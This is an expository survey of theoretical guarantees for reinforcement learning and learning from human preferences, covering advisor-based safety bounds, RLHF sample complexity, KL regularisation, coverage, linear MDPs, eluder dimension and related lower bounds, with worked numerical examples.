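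In both cases, the mentor has to be competent everywhere the learner might go. For the one-dimensional guarantee of 1 per cent over 10¹² steps, a mentor with the same total risk can have a risk of only 10⁻¹⁴ per step. Plaut and colleagues' theorem still holds for a worse mentor, but it limits the learner's risk only relative to the mentor's, so it gives little protection if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Kosoy calls the requirement on the advisor unrealistic for humans, and notes that it makes the framework unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes that people cannot avoid on their own. In a comment in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy says the plan is to relax such assumptions step by step. A predecessor of delegative reinforcement learning required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice, and a later protocol, HTDL, requires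 less than either delegative reinforcement learning or its predecessor.

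## Learning from human preferences over text

A mentor has to know what to do in every situation the learner reaches. Judging is often easier than doing, so developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers learn a reward from many such choices and train the model on it.

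Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, treat the text so far as the state, as in the earlier example of the conversational agent, and the next token as the action. Lengthening the text from 20 tokens to 1,000 raises the number of states, S, from 10¹⁰⁰ to about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) has a sample-complexity bound linear in S and concludes that RLHF is almost no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, which is reasonable for a small table of states but not for text.

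Feedback during an answer can help, as Kausik and colleagues illustrate with a combination lock. If the lock has ten dials of ten digits each, a learner that finds out only whether it opens may need 10¹⁰ tries. If the learner hears a click after each correct digit, 100 tries are enough.

Most theories of RLHF treat the prompt as a context and the whole answer as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. This removes the intermediate states and the horizon but leaves up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ actions, so theorists also assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. The size or dimension of that class then replaces S in the bounds, which also contain constants that depend on the range of the rewards and on how far the trained model moves from its starting point.

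### What a clear preference hides

The usual assumption is that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers differ in reward by z, a person prefers the better one with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is 50 per cent for z = 0, 73 per cent for z = 1 and 99.3 per cent for z = 5.

Learning the reward means inverting this curve. An error in the estimated probability becomes an error in z after division by the curve's slope, which is

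σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ).

The slope is 1/4 at z = 0, so the error grows fourfold. The error grows by a factor of 150 at z = 5 and by a factor of 22,000 at z = 10. If rewards can differ by up to B, a worst-case bound therefore contains a factor of order eᴮ.

When two answers differ in reward by 10, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until it does, the data show only a unanimous preference, which fits any large difference equally well. This matters for safety because a rude answer and a dangerous one may both lose to a good answer almost every time. If their rewards are 7 and 14 lower than the good answer's, they lose to it in 99.9 and 99.9999 per cent of comparisons.

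Part of the factor comes from the proof method. Estimation error falls with the square root of the sample size, so a factor of eᴮ in the error means e²ᴮ times as many comparisons. But a probability close to 1 is easier to estimate because the outcomes vary less, so measuring a single difference B to a fixed accuracy takes a number of comparisons proportional to eᴮ. With a standard error of 0.1, that is 400 comparisons for two equally good answers, 15,000 at B = 5 and 2.2 million at B = 10.

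A learner can avoid the rest by choosing better pairs to compare. Suppose the starting model's answer has reward 0 and two new answers have rewards 10 and 11. Comparing each new answer with the old one reveals almost nothing about which new answer is better, but when the learner compares the new answers with each other, the better one is preferred 73 per cent of the time, which a few dozen comparisons will detect.

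Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this into an algorithm called SE-POPO. It works in about B rounds. In each round, the learner compares its new answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the policy it ends up with becomes the next round's opponent. Even a weak opponent is enough to find a policy that is better by a constant amount, so after B rounds the opponent is good enough for the comparisons to be informative. The number of samples is of order

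dB⁷ ln(M/δ)/ε²,

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features that determine a preference.

The drawback is that the new bound grows with the seventh power of B. Ignoring other constants, B⁷ is smaller than e²ᴮ once B exceeds about 6.6. At B = 5, the new factor is about 78,000 and the old one about 22,000, while at B = 20 they are about 10⁹ and 10¹⁷. The theorem also assumes that the preference probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general classes.

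Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After three rounds of training, its win rate on new prompts was 73.3 per cent, against 73.0 for an earlier exploration method and 72.4 for a method without deliberate exploration. These gains are small, but another of their experiments supports the argument about slopes more directly. They trained one model on pairs of its own current answers, and another on pairs in which one answer came from the original model. The win rates against the original model were similar, at 91.2 and 89.4 per cent. The average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The published table assigns these two averages the other way round, which contradicts both the text and the main results.)

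### Coverage and the penalty for moving away

A reward function fitted to comparisons is reliable only for the kinds of answers that people compared. The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy π departs from the data distribution μ. It is the largest value of π(a|x)/μ(a|x) over all prompts x and answers a. A coefficient of 1,000 means that the policy may give some answer 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses paired data, so its coefficient is the largest product of two such ratios.

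For text, this ratio could be extremely large. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A policy that always gives this answer then has a coverage coefficient of about 10³⁰¹.

RLHF limits the ratio with a penalty. Developers usually maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, which is typically the model before RLHF. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

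π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. If rewards lie between 0 and B, then both exp(r/β) and Z lie between 1 and exp(B/β), so no answer can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as before.

This cap doesn't depend on the length of the answer or the size of the vocabulary, but it is still large. For B = 1 and β = 0.05, it is e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. B = 1 is also restrictive. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model no answer can beat another more than 73 per cent of the time. If the best answer should beat the worst 99.3 per cent of the time, B is 5 and the cap is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

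The guarantee of Wu and colleagues for recorded comparisons has explicit constants. For B = 1, it requires

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · ln(M/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C is the coverage coefficient for a pair of answers from the reference model. If the data come from that model, C is 1. With a million candidate reward functions, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 22,000 comparisons at β = 1 and about 10²² at β = 0.05.

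Some exponential growth is unavoidable with this kind of data. Suppose there are two possible answers and the reference model gives one with probability e⁻²⁰. If this rare answer has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, the best policy at β = 0.05 gives the rare answer half the time. But a learner with data from the reference model needs hundreds of millions of comparisons before it is likely to see that answer. The number of comparisons needed in this example is at least of order e^(1/β), so the proof's e^(2/β) is at most the square of what is necessary.

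### Pessimism and exploration

A learner with a fixed dataset can protect itself by being pessimistic. It computes a range of plausible rewards for each answer and maximises the low end. Suppose one answer averages 0.6 over 10,000 ratings and another averages 0.9 over two. A standard margin of error is √(2L/N), where N is the number of ratings and L is a logarithmic factor, set here to 10. The first answer's reward is then at least 0.555, but the second's could be anything between 0 and 1. A pessimistic learner therefore chooses the first.

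Pessimism helps because a learned reward is most likely to be far too high where data are scarce. A pessimistic method only needs data that cover the policy it is compared with, not every possible policy. But it cannot discover that an answer missing from the data would have been better.

If the learner can ask for new comparisons, optimism works instead. Like UCBVI, an optimistic learner uses the high end of each range, so it tries the second answer and soon finds out how good it is. For language models, a practical version adds a term to the training objective that favours reward functions under which the best policy would score highly. Chen and colleagues' simplified bonus lowers the probability of answers the model has already sampled, and they suspect this is why the model produced slightly longer answers.

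Calculating such ranges for a large model is difficult, so Wu and colleagues analyse a learner that does not use them. Their greedy method fits a reward, finds the best policy under the KL penalty and uses that policy to collect more data. It works because the penalty keeps every policy random, so the learner continues to try every response the reference model might produce. The regret bound then contains a factor of e^(1/β).

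In the example with a rare answer, that factor reflects a real delay. If the learner's first estimate puts both rewards at 0, it keeps sampling from the reference model. At two samples per round, it takes about 240 million rounds on average to see the rare answer. An optimistic learner would give that answer half the time from the start.

In simulations with six possible answers, Wu and colleagues found that greedy learners had slightly higher regret than optimistic ones. They used β = 1, where e^(1/β) is only 2.7, so the experiment could not show the exponential increase in regret from a small β.

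*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for greedy learning without the exponential in 1/β. The bound is of order d⁴(log T)²/(βC_min), where d is the number of features of an answer and C_min measures how well the available answers cover the feature space. Some such coverage condition is necessary, because the rare answer would otherwise be a counterexample. The theorem also assumes that the slope of the preference curve never falls below a positive constant, which the bound above omits. For the logistic curve that constant is of order e⁻ᴮ, so the result removes the exponential that comes from the penalty but not the one that comes from the reward range.

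### Logarithmic regret for a softer target

These bounds use KL-regularised regret, which compares the learner's policy with π* instead of the policy that earns the highest reward. The loss in each round is the difference in the penalised objective between π* and the learner's policy. KL-regularised regret can grow much more slowly than ordinary regret.

1. The loss equals β times the KL divergence of the learner's policy from π*.
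2. When the errors in the fitted reward are small compared with β, this is approximately the variance of those errors divided by 2β. An error of 0.01 at β = 0.05 therefore costs at most about 0.001.
3. After n useful observations, the squared error is of order 1/n. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T gives about ln T.

Without the penalty, a small error can make the learner switch answers, so the loss is proportional to the error and the total loss grows like √T, as it does for UCBVI.

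Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out how regret depends on the number of answers, K, when the learner observes a noisy reward for each answer. They prove an upper bound of order K(log T)²/β, apart from other logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order K(log T)/β. If β is below √(K/T), the penalty is too weak to help and regret returns to order √(KT).

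With 1,000 answers, β = 0.05 and all hidden constants set to 1, the logarithmic bound K(log T)²/β becomes smaller than the bound for a weak penalty, √(KT log T), only after about 4.4 billion rounds. The lower bound also shows that the dependence on K is unavoidable when the answers are unrelated. For text, K can be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, so a useful bound needs a reward class in which the score of one answer gives information about the scores of others. A version of the same algorithm for general reward classes has such a bound, in which a factor for the dimension of the class replaces K.

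Penalties other than KL also yield the logarithm. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) obtains it for a broader family of penalties, and Lee and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty is enough in their setting.

Low regret of this kind does not guarantee a high reward, because π* is designed to stay near the reference model. If the reference model gives one of the best answers with probability p, the expected reward of π* is at most β ln(1/p) below the maximum. At β = 0.05, this bound is 0.23 if p is 1 per cent and 0.69 if p is one in a million. When B is 1 and p is one in a million, the bound allows even a learner with no regret to lose more than two thirds of the reward at stake.

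### Bounded regret for the top answer

A user who wants only the best answer may not care how probable the others are. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, April 2026) therefore studies temperature-zero regret. The learner still collects data with a random policy, but its loss in each round is the true reward of the best answer minus that of the answer with the highest fitted reward.

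Kang proves that the greedy method's total expected regret stays below a fixed number, however many rounds there are. The proof requires the best answer to beat every other answer by at least a fixed gap under every reward function in the class. A fitted reward that is close enough to the true one then picks the best answer, so the loss is 0 rather than just small. The probability of a wrong pick falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum over all rounds is finite.

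The size of the fixed number is another matter. Let k be the number of answers a person sees in each comparison, and let g be the smallest amount by which a reward that picks wrong answers fits the data worse than the true one, when the answers come from the reference model. If rewards are centred so that they lie between −B/2 and B/2, the total regret is at most about B times

128 (ln k + B)² · e^(2kB/β) / g² · (ln(2N) + 1),

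where N is the number of candidate rewards needed to approximate the class closely. The table uses B = 1, k = 2, g = 0.01 and a list of a million rewards. The middle column is the requirement of Wu and colleagues calculated above.

| Penalty β | Largest density ratio | Comparisons for ε = 0.1 (Wu and colleagues) | Rounds before the bound is informative (Kang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁹ |
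| 0.2 | 148 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁸ | 10²² | 3 × 10⁴² |

Much of this growth comes from the proof, which allows for an improving policy that gives each informative answer as rarely as the penalty permits. Showing people four answers instead of two would provide more information, but it squares the exponential factor. Kang's theorem for recorded data from the reference model lacks this factor. With the same numbers, it requires about 62 million comparisons for an expected regret of 0.1, whatever β is.

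That does not remove the coverage problem, because coverage also affects g. If two rewards disagree only about an answer that the reference model almost never gives, they fit its data almost equally well, and g is tiny. Kang shows that g is positive by a compactness argument, which proves that a smallest value exists but does not give that value. For each class of rewards g is a constant, but the theorem allows it to be as small as 10⁻³⁰⁰ or smaller.

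The gap condition is even more restrictive. Kang defends it on the grounds that people can hardly distinguish answers with nearly equal rewards. But the condition applies to every answer the reference model could give, and a language model usually gives some probability to every paraphrase of its best answer. The condition also applies to every reward in the class. If the class contains a continuous path from a reward that prefers answer A to one that prefers answer B, some reward on that path ties the two, which the condition forbids. In a class without breaks, such as a linear model whose weights can take any value in a box, the condition can therefore hold only if all rewards already agree on the best answers, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of rewards.

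Kang's simulation uses a linear class with 25 weights and six answers. Kang acknowledges that this class violates the condition because it includes a reward that scores all answers equally, although the true reward has a gap of at least 0.27. The greedy method still did well. In an earlier version of the paper, its total regret after 200 rounds was 7.5 for β = 1, 5.9 for β = 1/2 and 5.5 for β = 1/3. The exponential factor in the bound grows by a factor of at least four million between β = 1 and β = 1/3, since the best answer was on average 1.9 better than the second-best. A weaker penalty evidently helped the learner a little here, presumably because it compared good answers more often.

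### What developers can measure

Developers choose β and k, and they can calculate the density ratio for any particular answer because both models assign it a probability. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over sampled answers gives an estimate of the KL divergence. The coverage coefficient is harder to estimate because it is the maximum of the ratio over all answers. Suppose a policy copies the reference model except that, once in 1,000 times, it gives an answer to which the reference model assigns a probability of 10⁻¹². Its KL divergence is about 0.02, but its coverage coefficient is 10⁹. Finding that answer would take about 1,000 samples, and more if the policy gave it less often.

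A fitted reward model can be used to estimate B, but it is least reliable for large reward differences, which are the ones that determine B. In the main results of Chen and colleagues, average rewards on new prompts range from −6.8 for Meta's own instruction-tuned model to −2.0 for SE-POPO. If those scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the averages alone differ by 4.7, which makes eᴮ at least 114. The rewards of individual answers probably differ by more.

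The gap between the best and second-best answers cannot be measured, because that would require finding the best of up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts and knowing its true reward. A developer who chooses among 16 sampled answers could estimate the gap within that set by having people compare the top two repeatedly. If the better one wins 60 per cent of the time, the gap is about 0.4. But this estimate covers one prompt and one set of samples, while the theorem requires a gap that holds for essentially all prompts and every reward in the class. The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Kang are small simulations. Chen and colleagues experimented on a language model, but they measured rewards and win rates, not coverage or gaps.

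## Bounds that measure the learner's hypotheses instead of the environment

Several of the bounds for learning from preferences contain the size of a class of reward functions instead of the number of possible texts. Similarly, if a learner starts with a limited set of hypotheses about how its environment behaves, or about how much each action is worth, its regret can depend on how hard those hypotheses are to tell apart rather than on the number of states.

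In the corridor where the forward action differs from cell to cell, if the learner knows that the pattern repeats every three cells, only eight patterns are possible. The learner then makes at most three wrong moves, whether the corridor has eleven cells or a million.

### Linear MDPs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, worked this out for linear MDPs. Here every state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its features φ₁, …, φ_d. The transition probabilities and the reward are weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights:

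P(s′|s, a) = φ₁μ₁(s′) + … + φ_dμ_d(s′), and r(s, a) = φ₁θ₁ + … + φ_dθ_d.

For example, a balloon might be in any of a million places. At each step, one of three winds carries it to a new place, and each wind has its own unknown distribution over the places. An action's features are the known probabilities that it puts the balloon into each wind, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To judge an action, the learner needs only three numbers, the average value of the places each wind leads to, even though three million transition probabilities remain unknown. An ordinary table is the special case with one feature per row, so d = SA.

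The algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), follows much the same cycle as UCBVI, with two main differences.

1. Instead of estimating transition probabilities from counts, it fits d weights by least squares for each step of the episode, so that the weighted features of past state-action pairs predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
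2. Its bonus for each pair is β/√m, where m is the effective number of past observations in the direction of the pair's features. For a table, m is the visit count plus one.

With high probability, the regret after T steps is of order √(d³H³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over K episodes, the bonuses at any one step of the episode add up to about β√(dK), just as the total bonus for a table grows with the square root of its size. The coefficient β contributes another factor of d because the estimated values depend on the same data as the fit. The proof therefore has to cover every value function the algorithm might produce, and the logarithm of their number is of order d².

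If all hidden constants are 1, this bound becomes informative after 10⁹ steps with ten features and 100 steps per episode. With 100 features it takes 10¹² steps, more than the 10¹¹ required by the best tabular rate for a million states and ten actions when transitions can change from step to step. Replacing S with d therefore helps in that environment only if there are fewer than about 46 features. For the conversational agent with 10¹⁰⁰ states, any realistic d gives a better bound.

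Later work reduced the dependence on d. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves regret of order d√(H³K), or dH√T, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and lowers the figure for 100 features to 10⁸ steps. A slightly earlier paper, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), reaches the same order only once T exceeds a minimum, which it gives as H¹⁰d¹⁶ in one place and as the larger of H⁴d¹⁰ and H⁵d⁶ in another. For ten features and 100 steps per episode, these minimums are 10³⁶ and 10¹⁸ steps.

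The theorem takes the features as given, and real environments are at best approximately linear. Jin and colleagues' regret bound gains a term of order ζdHT if the rewards and each row of transition probabilities are within ζ of linear ones, with the transition error measured in total variation (half the sum of the absolute errors). This term grows in proportion to T, so more experience never removes it. With d = 10 features and H = 100, the bound is vacuous however long the learner runs once ζ reaches about 0.001.

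### What the dimension does not replace

A bound without S can still contain large powers of the horizon H. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that if the best action in every state beats the others by at least some gap, LSVI-UCB's regret grows only with log T. The coefficient is d³H⁵ divided by the gap, which is 10¹⁷ with ten features (d = 10), H = 100 and a gap of 0.0001. The paper's lower bound, Hd divided by the gap, is 10⁷ for the same values, so the factor of 10¹⁰ between them may come from the analysis or the algorithm.

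For discounted rewards, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gave the first computationally efficient algorithm with near-optimal regret in linear MDPs. Its regret is of order

√(d³(1−γ)^(−7/2)T).

The discount alone multiplies the bound by about 3,160 at γ = 0.99 and by about 178,000 at γ = 0.999. With ten features and hidden constants of 1, the bound becomes informative after 10¹⁰ steps at γ = 0.99 and after 3 × 10¹³ steps at γ = 0.999. A finer version applies the full power of the discount horizon only to a term that grows like √d, so the constants that depend on the discount and those that depend on d do not fully multiply each other.

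The setting is also less dangerous than a single endless run. After each step, the environment returns to a random starting state with probability 1−γ, so a trap can ruin only the current episode.

### The eluder dimension

Most hypothesis classes are not linear. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for these classes in 2013, originally for bandits. It measures how many times a learner can encounter an input whose value its earlier data do not determine.

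Let F be a class of functions. An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if F contains two functions f and g with

(f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))² ≤ ε², but |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

An input x is independent of the inputs before it if two of the learner's hypotheses, f and g, almost agree on all of those inputs but still disagree about x. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, at some common scale no smaller than ε.

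In the corridor with the repeating pattern, each hypothesis assigns 0 or 1 to every cell, depending on which action moves the robot forward there. Three cells can be independent, but two patterns that agree on three consecutive cells agree everywhere, so the dimension is 3. If every pattern is possible, the dimension equals the number of cells where the robot has a choice. For linear functions, the dimension is d up to a logarithmic factor.

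The eluder dimension can be much larger than other measures of the same class. In the earlier example, the rules brake whenever a sensor reading exceeds some unknown level. With a million possible readings, their VC dimension is 1, their Littlestone dimension is 19, and their eluder dimension is about a million. The eluder dimension is so large because two rules with neighbouring levels differ on exactly one reading, so testing all the others can't separate them. It allows for the worst possible order of readings, but a learner that chose its own readings could find the level in 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range.

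### The decision-estimation coefficient

Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade and colleagues introduced a measure in 2021 that does give credit for well-chosen tests. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) asks how much reward a learner must risk when it cannot yet distinguish the remaining hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, present one version as follows. Let M̄ be the learner's current estimate of the environment, and let f^M(a) be the expected reward of action a under hypothesis M. The learner picks a distribution p over actions, and the coefficient is

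min over p, max over M of [best value of f^M − average of f^M(a) for a drawn from p],

where M ranges only over hypotheses whose predictions are close to those of M̄ for the actions the learner takes. "Close" means that the squared Hellinger distance, averaged over p, is at most ε². This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Suppose the estimate is that each of 200 levers gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, but one of them might do so with probability ½ + Δ. If the learner pulls levers at random, the average squared distance between this hypothesis and the estimate is about Δ²/400. This is at most ε² when Δ is at most about 20ε, so the learner cannot exclude those values of Δ, and the coefficient is about 20ε. The achievable ε shrinks like 1/√T, which gives the usual √T regret, multiplied by √200 for the number of levers.

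Adding a lever that never gives a reward but displays the number of the best lever reduces the coefficient from order ε to order ε², even though there are now more actions. Pulling the new lever with a probability of order ε² is enough to exclude every hypothesis that the estimate does not support, and it sacrifices only that share of the reward.

For ordinary hypotheses, the upper and lower bounds based on the DEC nearly match, so a large coefficient reflects real difficulty. However, the theorem limits only how much experience the algorithm behind the upper bound needs. It doesn't limit computing time, and the algorithm has to solve this minimisation over the whole hypothesis class at every step.

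### When good features are not enough

In a linear MDP, all the transitions are linear. If only the optimal values (the best achievable return of each action) are a weighted sum of d known features, learning can take exponentially long. This is true even though the learner has only d weights to find, and knowing the optimal values is enough to act well.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this for features that are nearly right. The environment is a binary tree with H levels, and one of the 2^(H−1) final states gives a reward of 1. Every state has a feature vector in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. At each level, the vector of the state on the path to the reward can serve as the weights, because it gives about 1 for that state and about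 0 for all the others. But the learner would already have to know that path to choose these weights.

If δ is the error of this approximation, any learner needs at least on the order of min(S, 2ᴴ, exp(dδ²/16)) runs. With H = 100 and δ = 0.1, about 110,000 features describe the values of 10³⁰ states to within a tenth of the total reward, but learning a policy that earns half the maximum reward still takes on the order of 10³⁰ runs. This holds even if the learner knows every transition, and for almost any choice of random features.

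The same construction yields an approximately linear MDP, which seems to contradict the result of Jin and colleagues. But the two results use different norms, since Du and colleagues allow an error of δ in each transition probability, while Jin and colleagues limit the total error in each row of the transition matrix. As with learned rewards, errors that are small in every entry can add up to a complete loss.

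*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) then showed that even with perfect features and a simulator, a planner can need a number of queries that is exponential in the feature dimension d or the horizon H, whichever is smaller. For discounted rewards, the number is exponential in d.

The environment has a huge number of actions with almost perpendicular features, and the same hidden action is best in every state. Any other action leads deeper into a tree, where the random reward at the last step depends only very slightly on which action is the hidden one. The hidden action's advantage multiplies with each step back towards the start, so a difference that is exponentially small at the end is large at the beginning. The planner has to find the hidden action by luck or measure the tiny difference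 in the final rewards.

The construction behind this lower bound uses about e^((d−1)/128) actions, where d is the number of features. With a long horizon, the proof rules out only planners that average fewer than about 170 queries when there are 1,000 features, or fewer than about 6 × 10³² when there are 10,000.

Both papers list additional assumptions under which the cost is polynomial again:

- Transitions and rewards are deterministic, and the optimal values are exactly linear.
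- The learner has a simulator, and the best action beats the others by a gap that is not too small in every state. The example of Weisz and colleagues violates this at its last steps.
- The learner has a simulator, and the values of every policy are linear, not just those of the best one. If they are only linear to within δ, the learner can reach an error of about δ√d, but insisting on an error of order δ makes the cost exponential.
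- The features of every state-action pair are weighted averages of the features at a modest number of pairs.
- The environment is a linear MDP, or has a low "Bellman rank", a more general limit on how many independent kinds of error the candidate value functions can make.

A linear MDP avoids the problem because averaging any next-step values over its transitions gives a linear function of the features. The features can therefore always express the function that LSVI-UCB's regression has to fit, even while the value estimates are still wrong.

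Demonstrations can also reduce the number of samples a learner needs. Du and colleagues prove that a learner can need exponentially many samples if it knows only that the best policy is linear in the features, with a clear margin between the best action and the rest. If it can also watch this policy act, it needs only polynomially many, using behaviour cloning.

### An agent with a small memory

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) limits what the agent remembers and places no restrictions on the environment. After each observation, the agent updates an internal state by a fixed rule, such as keeping the last few video frames. It learns a score for each pair of internal state and action using an optimistic form of Q-learning, a method that adjusts these scores without a model of the environment.

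Let S be the number of internal states, and consider the best policy that uses only these. Its averaging time τ measures how quickly its average reward settles: from any history, the expected average over n steps is within τ/n of the long-run average. The agent's regret relative to the best of all policies is at most

(120√(SA ln(2T²)) + 5τ)T^(4/5) + 4ΔT + (54SA + 18 ln T)T^(1/5) + 2τ⁵.

The bound does not include the number of environment states, which may be infinite, but in exchange it includes the term 4ΔT. The distortion Δ measures how much the best achievable discounted return from taking a given action can differ between histories that leave the agent in the same internal state. It is the largest such difference over all internal states, actions and planning horizons of at least τ.

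Even with no distortion, the bound is vacuous until about 4 × 10¹⁸ steps for an agent with 11 internal states, two actions and τ = 10. For 1,000 internal states, ten actions and τ = 100, it is vacuous until about 4 × 10²⁵ steps. The designer can reduce the distortion by giving the agent more memory, but the number of steps needed for an informative bound grows roughly as S^2.5, where S is the number of internal states. One more bit of memory doubles S and makes that number nearly six times as large.

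Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds tend to be very weak. They simulated a service station where slow service drives future customers away. The agent remembered only whether a customer was present, although arrivals depended on the longest of the last twelve service times. It still learned to prefer fast service, whereas two simpler agents stayed with slow service, though one briefly tried fast service. With the schedules from the proof, the agent improved only after a very long time, but it learned much faster with smoother schedules. Dong and colleagues suspect that the T^(4/5) term is avoidable and conjecture that T^(2/3) is the best possible.

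Some of the permanent loss, however, is unavoidable in certain environments, where every policy that relies on the internal state loses at least Δ per step. A better proof or algorithm could therefore lower the bound there by at most a factor of 4. Some older methods that merge states can lose about τΔ per step, which is 250 times the new bound when τ = 1,000.

### When a permanent loss is tolerable

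Δ is a difference in total discounted return, while the loss is per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee is vacuous once Δ reaches 0.25. At a discount horizon of 100, returns can be as high as 100, so the guarantee is only useful if the best returns from any two histories that the agent confuses differ by less than 0.25% of that maximum. Longer horizons make this requirement stricter.

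If Δ is 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.004 per step in the long run. When the worst outcome is a step without reward, this is a loss of 0.4 per cent, which most applications could accept. But if the reward scale has to include a serious accident, counted as a loss of 1, the same bound permits one accident every 250 steps. To limit accidents to one in a billion steps, Δ would have to be at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In general, the bound is strong enough for a safety claim only if 4Δ is at most the acceptable accident rate times the loss from one accident.

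Applying the bound also requires establishing Δ. Because Δ is a maximum over all possible histories, testing cannot show that it is small, and forgetting one detail that separates a safe command from a destructive one can make it large. The maximum is sometimes too pessimistic, since a history that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one.

The guarantee does not cover irreversible accidents. In Kosoy's two-state example, the policy that always takes the safe action averages a reward of 1 from the start and 0 from inside the trap. Because its average reward never converges to the same value from every history, τ is infinite and the bound is vacuous, even though the agent has perfect memory.

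### Dimension and entropy in Kosoy's programme

Kosoy's bound for a learner with an advisor grows as a power of the number of hypotheses, which is why it was already so large for a corridor with ten dangerous cells. Kosoy aims to replace the number of hypotheses with finer measures, starting with learners that have no advisor and environments that have no traps.

The first results are for deterministic environments and use a "prediction dimension", a relative of the eluder dimension in which the competing hypotheses must agree exactly with everything the learner has observed. For example, the environment might be a grid of cells that are each on or off. The same unknown rule updates every cell based on its own state, the states of its eight neighbours and which of two actions the agent chose. The reward is the average of a local function over the cells. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has about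 10³⁰¹⁰ states, but the prediction dimension is at most 2⁹ × 3 = 1,536 for a grid of any size.

The other measure is the entropy of the prior, the learner's average uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. For N equally likely hypotheses it is ln N, or 6.9 for 1,024 corridors, and it is lower if the learner favours simple hypotheses. The regret bound depends on both the dimension and the entropy. As a fraction of the maximum return, regret shrinks like the square root of 1−γ if the environment resets regularly, but only like the cube root if it never does. Ignoring other constants, reducing regret to 1 per cent takes a discount horizon of 10,000 with regular resets and a million without them.

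A later theorem restores the square root without resets and covers random transitions, but no longer benefits from low entropy. As γ approaches 1, it bounds normalised regret, averaged over the prior, by a constant times

τ · D_loc · √((D_cov + 1) · D_el · (1−γ) ln(1/(1−γ))).

Here τ is the largest difference in long-run value between two states, and D_el is a variant of the eluder dimension. D_loc is the number of dimensions spanned by the hypotheses' predictions for a single state-action pair. D_cov measures how quickly the number of distinguishable hypotheses grows as the resolution gets finer, and is 0 for a finite list.

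If the hypotheses include every possible table, these dimensions can be as large as SA for D_el, S for D_loc and S²A for D_cov. For a million states and ten actions, the factor multiplying τ is then about 10¹⁶, so the formula is useful only for much smaller classes. In random versions of the grid, a single action can change all the cells at once, which makes D_loc exponential in the number of cells. Splitting each step into a series of updates to one cell at a time can avoid this. Because the theorem describes a limit, it gives no threshold for how close γ must be to 1 before the bound applies.

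### Hypotheses that leave things open

The bounds in this programme still assume that one hypothesis describes the environment exactly. Appel and Kosoy call this unrealistic for agents in the physical world, which is far more complex than any agent. In their framework, a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions. The outcome in each round may follow any distribution in that set, and which one may depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, a household robot could have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for what people will do. The framework is part of a broader theory that Kosoy calls infra-Bayesianism.

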